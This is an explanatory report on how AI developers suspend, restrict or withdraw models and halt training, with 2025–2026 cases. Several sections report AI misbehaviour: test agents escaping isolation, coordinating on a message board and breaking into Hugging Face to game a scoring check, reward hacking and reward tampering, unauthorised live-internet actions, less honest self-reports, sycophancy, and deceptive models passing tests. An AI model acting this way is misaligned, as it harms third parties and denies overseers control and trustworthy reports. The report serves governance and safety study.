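# Suspending the Deployment or Training of a Capable AI System: Feasibility, Cost and Order of Steps

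## The stages of AI development that can be suspended

An AI developer that comes to doubt the safety of one of its models can withdraw the model from customers, bar its own staff from using it, halt its training, or delay the next model. Doing one or more of these is a suspension if the developer keeps the option of starting again. A large model is usually in several kinds of use at once, so ending one often leaves the others running.

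Developers tend to decide whether to suspend a system before the evidence is complete. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. Critical is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards or a halt. In OpenAI's policy it covers a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets when given only a goal. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI responded by expanding its tests, slowing Astra's development and pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Because Astra had no customers yet, OpenAI could suspend only internal stages, which the public does not see.

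### From the first training run to release

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of data. It produces a set of weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and the developer saves copies of them, known as checkpoints, during the run. A model that only predicts text has few ways to act on the world, so the main hazard at this stage is probably theft, since anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, points out that taking a model off the market ends misuse by customers and ending internal use ends the risks of internal use, but ending a training run does not end the risk of theft, because the weights still exist.

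The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, often by writing and running code, and training adjusts it towards whatever scores well. The model may learn reward hacking, which means getting the score without doing what the task was for. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) groups this with deception and unauthorised access as behaviours that become more dangerous as models improve. All three are forms of misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue aims or take actions that its developers did not intend. Before August 2026, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on frontier RL runs and internal deployments, which it considered its highest-risk workloads because both can give an advanced model access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. With that access, a model can do damage during training, before there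 is a finished product to test.

Evaluation happens both during and after training. Testers measure what a checkpoint can do and how it behaves, but testing for dangerous abilities carries some of the same danger. To learn whether a model can break into a computer system, testers have to let it try, and the sandbox (the sealed-off environment in which it runs) has to withstand the attempt. Even a good result is inconclusive. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, warn that a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave as testers want until it has passed.

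Internal deployment is the developer's own use of the model, mainly for coding and AI research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) defines it by the "privileged tasks" a model performs: AI research and engineering, safety research, producing training data, evaluating models, and maintaining the company's core infrastructure. A flaw in a model that does this work could pass into its successor, which is one reason for proposing a waiting period before a new model may help build the next one. According to METR, a misaligned agent in this position might sabotage research, copy its own weights off company hardware, or win over human supporters. Staff can also misuse the model, and some of them work with "helpful-only" variants, which lack the safety filters applied to the customer version.

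Developers may use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyber-offence abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues). *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* (Acharya and Delaney) describes a gap of months as normal, and argues that the industry's security is likely insufficient against the most capable thieves, including nation-states. Legislators have begun to treat this period as hazardous in itself. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models.

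External deployment makes the model available to customers or the public, usually through an interface that leaves the weights with the developer. This gives many more people access to the model, some of them malicious, and METR accepts that testing before release can prevent many of the harms these users would otherwise cause. But a model can become more dangerous after release even if its weights don't change. O'Brien and colleagues describe how outsiders find better ways to prompt a model, connect it to new tools or build it into agents that work alone for long periods. A developer may therefore come to doubt a model's safety months after releasing it.

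### One pool of computing power

All these activities draw on the same scarce resource, computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI ended 2025 with computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Over that year OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference, the running of finished models for users, whereas in 2024 the larger share had gone to R&D. Anthropic devotes a larger share to R&D than OpenAI does. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 came to $8.9 billion, and *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that less than a third of that went to serving customers.

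Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies and found that final training runs, the ones that produced released models, accounted for 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, also Chinese. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and models that were never released. Because these are shares of spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, the final runs' share of the computation actually performed is probably somewhat higher. If OpenAI's 2024 proportion had held in 2025, its final runs would have used about a twentieth of all its compute. A developer that halts only one such run therefore leaves most of its research going.

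Pausing training has also freed some chips. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety when it paused frontier training efforts in August 2026. Capacity can also move between companies. Willison (2026) quotes a filing in which SpaceX describes using its data centres to train its own model, Grok 5, while renting part of them to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Either company can end the arrangement with 90 days' notice.

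The effect of a suspension on overall risk thus depends partly on how the developer uses the freed computing capacity. A developer that withdraws a model from customers and gives the chips to its research teams may finish its next model sooner. It could instead use the chips to multiply its safety research, which starts from a low base. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that, during one week in July 2026, safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D compute and R&D done by AI itself used about 12%. If Anthropic had stopped the AI-driven work and given all of that capacity to safety, the safety share would have tripled.

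The transfer is slower than this arithmetic suggests. Under OpenAI's stricter rules, a significant number of Astra workloads had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure environments, and the monitoring OpenAI now requires uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers. Outsiders can rarely tell where the capacity went. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants third-party auditors to check what they publish, since a company could otherwise continue a forbidden activity on unmonitored chips.

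### What counts as a suspension

A suspension is a temporary stop to one or more activities involving an AI model, with the option of resuming. Reducing an activity does not count. The developer has to keep what it would need to restart, which in practice means the weights and, for a training run, the latest checkpoint and the training setup. It does not have to set a date for resuming or even expect to resume. Because a suspension applies to specific activities, the statement "We have suspended the model" is incomplete unless the company also says whether it has stopped sales, staff use, training or all of them.

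Restricting access is a milder measure than suspension. O'Brien and colleagues sort a developer's possible responses to a dangerous deployed model into five kinds: blocking particular users, limiting how often anyone can call the model, removing features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. The first four are restrictions, because they leave the model in service. In one of their scenarios, a company finds that customers have turned its model into agents that run a destabilisation campaign, and it responds by cutting the number of prompts per hour for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services. The distinction is less clear when a company forbids one entire use, such as AI research by its own staff, and permits the rest, because it has suspended that activity but only restricted the model.

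The fifth kind covers both removing a model from the market and destroying it, which should be treated separately. A developer can reverse a removal in an afternoon, but deleting the weights is final. Deletion is the only one of these measures that ends the risk of someone stealing the weights from the developer, though it doesn't affect copies already taken. It also destroys the best evidence of what was wrong with the model. A suspension by definition keeps the weights, so it always carries some risk of theft, which only better security can reduce. Retiring a model means ending the service permanently, often because a newer model has replaced it, and need not involve any safety concern.

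Slowing AI development is called pacing, which Lifland defines as intervening to delay the time at which AIs of a given capability appear. A company could pace itself by capping AI R&D at a tenth of its compute, without stopping any activity. It could apply the cap throughout, or only when a risk assessment or capability threshold requires it. A suspension can be a means of pacing, but some suspensions don't slow anything, such as withdrawing an old model from sale. Even a halt to training may slow progress less than it appears to. Lifland argues that if researchers keep finding better methods while large runs wait, the unused improvements build up into an overhang, which the company can use quickly once training restarts and which rivals may steal in the meantime.

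A general moratorium on AI would bind many developers and cover a class of systems, and someone would have to check compliance. A single company can suspend its own model on its own authority, within hours if necessary, but its competitors can continue.

### What each suspension stops

Suppose a developer stops exactly one activity and leaves the rest alone.

| Activity suspended | What stops | What continues | Risk that falls | Risk that remains |
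|---|---|---|---|---|
| External deployment | Use by customers and the public | Staff use, training, evaluation | Misuse by outside users | Misuse by staff; misaligned agents inside the company; theft |
| Internal deployment | Use for coding, research and training data | Sales, training runs, work by older models | Sabotage or misuse from inside; flaws passing into the successor through the model's work | Misuse by customers; unsafe behaviour in training; theft |
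| Evaluation with tools | Tests in which the model runs code or uses networks | Training, staff use, sales | Escape from the test environment | All risks of the continuing uses, about which the developer now learns less; theft |
| RL run | The model's attempts at tasks and the updates that follow | Use of the latest checkpoint, experiments, other runs | Unsafe actions during the run; further gains in ability from it | Whatever the checkpoint can already do; theft |
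| Pretraining run | Creation of a new base model | Use of existing models, RL on them, research | Early arrival of a more capable model | All risks from existing models; overhang; theft |
| All capability research and training | Experiments and runs aimed at a successor | Sales, other staff use, safety research | Growth in capability, including the overhang | Misuse and misaligned action by existing models; theft |

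Suspending evaluation deprives the developer of information about the model it doubts, whereas the other suspensions in the table reduce its capability or revenue. OpenAI seems to have considered this in August 2026, when it moved safety and alignment workloads into its secured environments first and continued smaller-scale training and evaluations while its largest planned RL run stayed on hold.

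### Two hard cases

Suppose a company keeps a model from customers while its own staff and agents use it every day. If customers previously had access, the company has suspended only external deployment. If they never had access, it has only delayed a release. For its first six weeks, Mythos Preview was used internally but had not been released to customers. Some models may never be released to the public, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, and they then miss the outside testing and scrutiny that come with a launch. A company could truthfully announce that nobody outside can use a questionable model while that model writes code and training data for its successor. A definition of suspension based only on public access would count the model as suspended while it did some of its most consequential work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal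 deployment, found that governance of this stage appeared to be absent.

A developer can also halt a training run but continue using its latest checkpoint. The checkpoint keeps every ability it had when the run stopped, can gain more from better tools and prompting, and can still do research that contributes to a successor. The halt only prevents further gains from that run, so it may help a good deal if the developer is worried about the next increase in capability, but much less if the worry is about the existing model.

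A developer could get around this definition by loading the halted run's checkpoint, slightly changing the mix of tasks and starting a "new" run under another name. The old run would still be formally suspended, but the risk would be the same as if it had resumed. A better test is whether any training is still making weights derived from the suspect checkpoint more capable.

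## Withdrawing a model from its users

Customers use a hosted model by sending requests to servers that the developer or one of its cloud partners controls, so they never hold a copy. The developer can withdraw the model by having those servers refuse requests or pass them to another model. The weights stay where they are, so the developer can reverse the change later.

### Taking a model offline

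Anthropic had to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing them. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company received a US government order at 5:21 pm Eastern time barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The order took effect at once. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off every user because it could not reliably check nationality in real time.

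The programmer Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute through the API, which other software uses to call a model. The last reply came shortly before 9:58 pm. A minute later, a little over four and a half hours after the order had reached Anthropic, the script got an error message. The message included an instruction to switch to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, but the API did not switch users automatically. That may be the better design for businesses, because an error makes it clear that the customer needs to act, whereas a product tuned to the old model can go wrong without anyone noticing if the developer silently substitutes a weaker one.

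Anthropic also sold the models through other companies' clouds, and needed those companies' help to withdraw them there. LBC reported that Amazon's cloud unit said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions". Restoring access required the same cooperation. On 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 in its own products first, and promised Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's customers only that it would restore their access as quickly as possible.

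A sudden withdrawal is hardest on customers whose agents are in the middle of a job. Google Cloud advertises that Fable 5 can work for days at a time, and lists its retirement date as no sooner than 8 June 2027. That date helps customers plan for an orderly retirement, but it did not protect them from the suspension in June. An agent loses its model at the next call, and if it was halfway through moving a database, for example, someone has to work out what it had finished. The customer can try to continue with another model, but a reviewer at the technology site ServeTheHome, whose development project stopped this way, found Opus 4.7 and 4.8 much less accurate at the same work. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to examine how far they had built such models into their tools and what they would need to keep operating.

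### The Deployment Corrections framework

O'Brien, Ee and Williams had worked through many of these problems three years earlier. Their *Deployment corrections* seems to be the first systematic treatment of what a developer should do when a released model turns out to be dangerous. They borrowed its four stages from incident response in cybersecurity. To prepare, the developer decides which events would trigger a response and who may order one, and agrees on fallbacks with customers. It then monitors the model for those events. If one occurs, it contains the harm, tells the relevant authorities and looks for the cause. To recover, it tests a repair, preferably with outside experts, before restoring service.

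Normally the security team would take a problem to the head of security, who would call a meeting. O'Brien and colleagues describe a case in which that would be too slow. Between one and two in the morning, about 15% of a model's replies stop matching the users' prompts. One copy of the model, working on a user's goal, has been hijacking requests to other copies to get more computing power. An automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential customers. The team investigates until five. The chief executive and the head of security are both asleep, so the team's leader consults a written playbook and shuts the model down without further permission. They compare this kind of shared authority to the cord in Toyota's factories that any worker can pull to stop the production line. Wide authority also has a drawback, because if alarms are too sensitive, the company will interrupt its customers for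 nothing and its staff will start to ignore the alarms.

Most incidents should require something milder than a shutdown, and which restriction comes first depends on the threat. The developer can cap requests if the problem is the volume of output, or remove web browsing and other tools if agents are taking harmful actions. It can also limit how much text the model can consider at once, stop customers from training their own variants, or filter out particular outputs such as virus genomes.

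Restricting the model to vetted users is a bigger step. In one example from the framework, evidence emerges that someone has used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer keeps the model running for safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the fault. This works only if the vetted accounts are secure. In another scenario, attackers use another company's leaked model to defeat a hosted model's filters. The hosted model's developer cuts off even its vetted customers, because the attackers could break into their accounts.

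A rollback, which replaces a deployed model with an earlier version, also assumes that the earlier version lacks the fault. That is plausible for a defect introduced by a recent update, but much less so for a tendency to deceive or seek power, which an older model from the same company might share. In the hijacked-requests scenario, the developer therefore refuses to bring back any earlier model until it has tested that model for the same behaviour.

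O'Brien and colleagues also want developers to reserve the right in their contracts to restrict or withdraw a model. A guarantee of minimum uptime puts pressure on the developer to restore a dangerous model early, so it needs exceptions for emergencies, and the developer should settle in advance what refunds it would owe. Hospitals, energy companies and others for whom an outage could be dangerous would have to maintain a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. The framework leaves open how a company should divide the authority to restrict or withdraw a model.

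*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), from the same group, places deployment corrections within a wider set of defences but repeats the same five kinds of measure. Companies, meanwhile, have learned to restrict single requests. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models can pause in the middle of an answer while a separate model checks whether the answer is dangerous. When Fable 5's filters block a request, Anthropic's system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8, which amounts to withdrawing Fable 5 for that request.

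Anthropic is also drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. The proposed scale rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. O'Brien and colleagues had told developers to set thresholds for action, but gave only examples. An agreed scale would help developers decide in advance whether a finding justifies adding a new filter or withdrawing the model.

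### The rollback and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI carried out a fast rollback in April 2025. On 24 April the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several changes had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but together they had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because a small trial with users had gone well.

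On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. Free users got the old version back first and paying users later on Tuesday 29 April, according to The Decoder (2025).

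In the second case, OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 as a replacement for GPT-4o, which it removed from ChatGPT after 451 days as the default model. It did not present the removal as an emergency. Users protested, and OpenAI soon restored the model for paying customers. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* puts the reversal within 24 hours, while Fortune (2026) dates the announcement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to some days after the launch. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

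Withdrawing a model is technically easy, at least under good conditions. In April OpenAI had a recent, familiar version to go back to, and nobody had had time to depend on the faulty one. O'Brien and colleagues had already described two similar cases: Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days. They worried that companies would become less willing to act once other products relied on a model, and the events of August 2025 give that worry some support.

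Users' attachment was partly emotional and partly practical. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o and found signs of a personal bond, such as companionship, in 402 (27%). Other users had spent a long time fitting the model into their work and complained of losing it without notice. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from a longer period. Users in those posts likewise argued about the relationships they had formed, whether the replacement was adequate, and whether the decision was reasonable. People who post under a protest hashtag are those who mind most, so neither study shows how common such feelings were among users in general.

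OpenAI gave way to users and restored GPT-4o within days, even though it had at least one welfare reason to leave the model off. It had listed less "emotional reliance" than with GPT-4o among GPT-5's safety improvements. This is a little uncomfortable, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would also have restored a model it considered dangerous.

OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before it finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. According to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users still chose the model by then, and business customers could keep using it in their custom chatbots until 3 April. Notice and a gradual transition probably help a good deal, but a developer that has just discovered a serious danger cannot offer them.

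### Astra's restricted release

A developer can avoid some of this trouble by restricting a model before anyone depends on it. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra, the model whose cyber abilities had worried it in August, met its Critical threshold. Under the release terms in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the public would soon get the model, but at first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. That access would then widen through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive use.

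Restricting such a model is difficult because attackers and defenders want much the same thing from it. During testing, Astra found two previously unknown software flaws and used them in an attack, and OpenAI began reporting both to the software's maintainers. A company that wanted to find similar flaws in its own systems would have to wait for access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some legitimate defensive work by businesses and public agencies.

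Monitoring can also disrupt ordinary users' work. OpenAI warned that its monitoring could mistake harmless activity, including long agent tasks unrelated to security, for misuse or unauthorised behaviour. In ChatGPT or the company's coding tool, Codex, users may have to review a flagged action before the task continues, while a flagged task running through the API stops.

In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI gave no figure in its announcement for how much legitimate work was blocked. Whether the restrictions are worth the legitimate work they block depends largely on how soon attackers can get similar abilities elsewhere. If that takes a long time, delaying defenders' access does little harm. If it takes a few months, defenders should have access as early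 as possible, and a small testing group that grows quickly makes more sense than a lasting ban.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

Four weeks later OpenAI held back a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The expert reactions that the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, published on 29 September are about this decision, not the restricted release of the original Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) called the decision a delay, but *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the company had dropped a launch planned for October and would work on the safety of future models instead. Zeff's account is more detailed, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also describes a choice not to release the model, so we conclude that OpenAI cancelled the roll-out.

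GPT-6.1 was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Because the model had no customers, OpenAI did not have to move anyone to another version or interrupt running agents.

The experts welcomed the decision, with reservations. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, argued that such decisions should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem, which matters for OpenAI's next release. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, supported withholding the model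 but said the published information did not show how likely it was to cause harm.

### Why released weights cannot be recalled

All of these measures depend on the developer controlling the servers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own or rented machines, share further copies, and retrain the model to remove its refusals. The developer cannot shut down these copies and usually has no list of who holds them. It can take down its own download page, but that does not affect existing copies.

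In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Sam Altman explained the caution by writing that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back", as The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* reported. The developer of such a model has only one chance to get the safety testing right. If testers discover a new danger a month after release, the developer can publish a warning or a safer version, but users can ignore both.

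A developer cannot withdraw a stolen copy of a model, and may not know that the theft has happened. A copy hosted by a trusted partner is easier to withdraw, because a contract can require the partner to shut the model down on request. O'Brien and colleagues recommend such terms, but exclude open models from their framework because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable.

They do see a limited role for cloud companies. Running a large model for many users takes a lot of computing power, most of which sits in big data centres, so cloud companies could sometimes identify a harmful service and cut it off. This could make it harder to use a stolen model on a large scale. It would not stop somebody from running a single copy on private hardware, and for some dangers, such as help with designing a pathogen, a single copy may be enough.

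### Who can order a withdrawal

The European Commission has the clearest standing power to have a model withdrawn. Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, allows it to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate the model and accept binding commitments to safety measures instead. It gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and appears not to have used them to withdraw a model. The powers cover only the EU market, so a developer could comply by cutting off European users. National authorities in the EU have comparable powers over particular AI systems that present a risk, including products built on these models.

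Data protection law has already led to one withdrawal. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about a month.

The American order of June 2026 had a wider effect than either. It formally barred only foreign nationals, but everyone lost access to two models. The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. Under that act, the Commerce Department can privately inform a company by letter that it needs an export licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chip technology to China, but never on this scale.

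The government's case for the suspension looks weak on the public evidence. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code exploiting one of them. Anthropic then found that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the suspension denied attackers very little. The company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms in routine coding. The government restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

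*US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (Reuters, 2026) reported that both supporters and opponents of AI regulation criticised the order. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models but wants a transparent process set out in law and based on technical evidence.

Governments can also get a company to restrict a model without issuing an order. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that in the same month, after a request from the Trump administration, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to customers the US government had cleared. Only a voluntary testing scheme existed at the time. OpenAI scheduled the wider release for 9 July, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026).

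According to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require AI developers to maintain the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their systems. Large developers can already do this with hosted models, as Anthropic showed in one evening.

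## Halting training: the pauses of 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic suspended cyber tests, parts of their RL training and, in Anthropic's case, the start of a pretraining run. Nobody outside the companies could see this work, whereas customers notice at once when a model disappears, as they did with Fable 5 in June. OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

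### The July incidents

In July OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI left off the safeguards it applies for customers. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the agents got past the controls that isolated them from the internet. Between 8 and 13 July they broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is about the same size, played a smaller part.

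Agents working on separate tasks pooled their discoveries on an improvised message board. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to investigate. They found 1,200 agents on the board, 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

The agents did all this to raise a test score. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the board were among them. Most agents had already found the hidden answers by cheating. But some had read that the scoring also checked how an agent reached its answer, and the agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to satisfy that check. OpenAI's own version of the scoring left the check out, so the attack gained them nothing.

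OpenAI did not notice for about a week that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. After an internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, and it publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

OpenAI's cyber tests had already stopped once that month. On 4 July heavy agent activity brought down an internal service, and the security team closed a known weakness, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. In late May another team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know how significant this was. The tests seem to have resumed because the service worked again, before anyone had explained what the agents had been doing with it. The agents were attacking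 Hugging Face within days.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, and on 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The incidents happened in an outside partner's test environment, where someone had mistakenly left internet access open. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it use. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions across its cyber tests, most of them by Mythos 5 and two involving GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

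Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems. The first was that the models were willing to do real harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The second was what Anthropic calls motivated reasoning. Testers had told the models that their surroundings were simulated, and the models may have interpreted evidence of the real internet in a way that let them keep believing this. Anthropic was still investigating how much the models had understood.

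Although all of this happened during tests, both companies also stopped some training, partly because RL gives a model much the same tools and access as a cyber test does, and partly because RL may have taught the models to behave this way. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to its research model and found that agents had probed their surroundings and communicated without permission more and more often as the run went on, and that training had rewarded some of the probing.

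Anthropic tested the idea by training an Opus-class model on 80 real RL environments in which models had cheated or could have. An environment combines a task, a setting and a way of scoring the result. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several public Claude models misbehaved less. A normal run presumably includes far less training on faulty environments, so the experiment shows that cheating in training can produce such behaviour, but not how much it contributed in July.

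### OpenAI's pauses, July to September

OpenAI began stopping the active ExploitGym runs on 19 July. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had also deactivated and encrypted the research model and barred researchers from using it. It kept the weights, so the model was suspended rather than deleted.

Immediately after the incident, the company also paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters, the linked computers on which it runs experiments. The pause applied to runs that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, but not to runs that only produced text. OpenAI's products stayed available. OpenAI soon restored a more limited and secure way to execute code, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, while others needed further changes.

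The two-week pause applied to RL training on the latest models OpenAI meant to release, including some of Astra's training. OpenAI did not report halting pretraining. During the pause, engineers hardened the research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and extended monitoring to more runs. OpenAI also strengthened its alignment training and raised the standard of behaviour it required. Smaller-scale training then continued under stricter controls.

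The timing and cause of this pause are less clear. OpenAI disclosed it on 18 August without giving a start or end date. Fortune reported that the company told reporters that day that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" and also cited Astra's cyber abilities. But on 1 September OpenAI wrote that it had paused for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident to harden its training infrastructure. If the two weeks began when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, they ended around 3 August, several days before it reached its conclusion about Astra. In that case, the incident caused the pause, and Astra explains only the later measures.

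OpenAI reached that conclusion on the evening of 6 August and announced it the next day. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused every internal activity involving Astra that did not yet meet a higher security standard. To continue or resume, an activity needed an isolated test environment, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection and encryption of the weights, and additional monitoring. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. Suspending all work that falls short of a standard, rather than stopping a named run, has the advantage that a team can't escape the suspension by renaming its run.

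The longest hold applied to OpenAI's largest planned RL run, which was for future versions of Astra. On 18 August OpenAI said that before the run went ahead, smaller runs and evaluations had to show how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked, and there had to be more evidence of alignment. The run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, after putting its new safety and security requirements in place. If the hold began when the incident came to light, it lasted about five and a half weeks. On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

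The infrastructure conditions are the easiest of these to judge, because an environment either has the required isolation or lacks it. Evidence of alignment is harder to judge because it is a matter of degree. OpenAI reported that Astra had behaved much better than Sol in its tests, but did not specify in its announcement of the restart what result would have kept the run on hold.

### Isolation, monitoring and the 30-minute rule

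OpenAI designed its new isolation rules on the assumption that some barriers will fail. Any workload that runs model-written code now needs a stronger sandbox, and so does ordinary software that a model's output could compromise. Riskier workloads have no open route to the internet, and OpenAI designed the network controls so that breaking into one workload or service should not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back permanent access rights. It is investing in automated tests in which its own models continuously attack these boundaries. The strictest rules apply to Astra, models built for cyber work and all other cyber-related research.

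Monitoring failed in July mainly because OpenAI did not run it on the evaluations in which the incident happened. The company already had systems that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before acting. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from the same incident.

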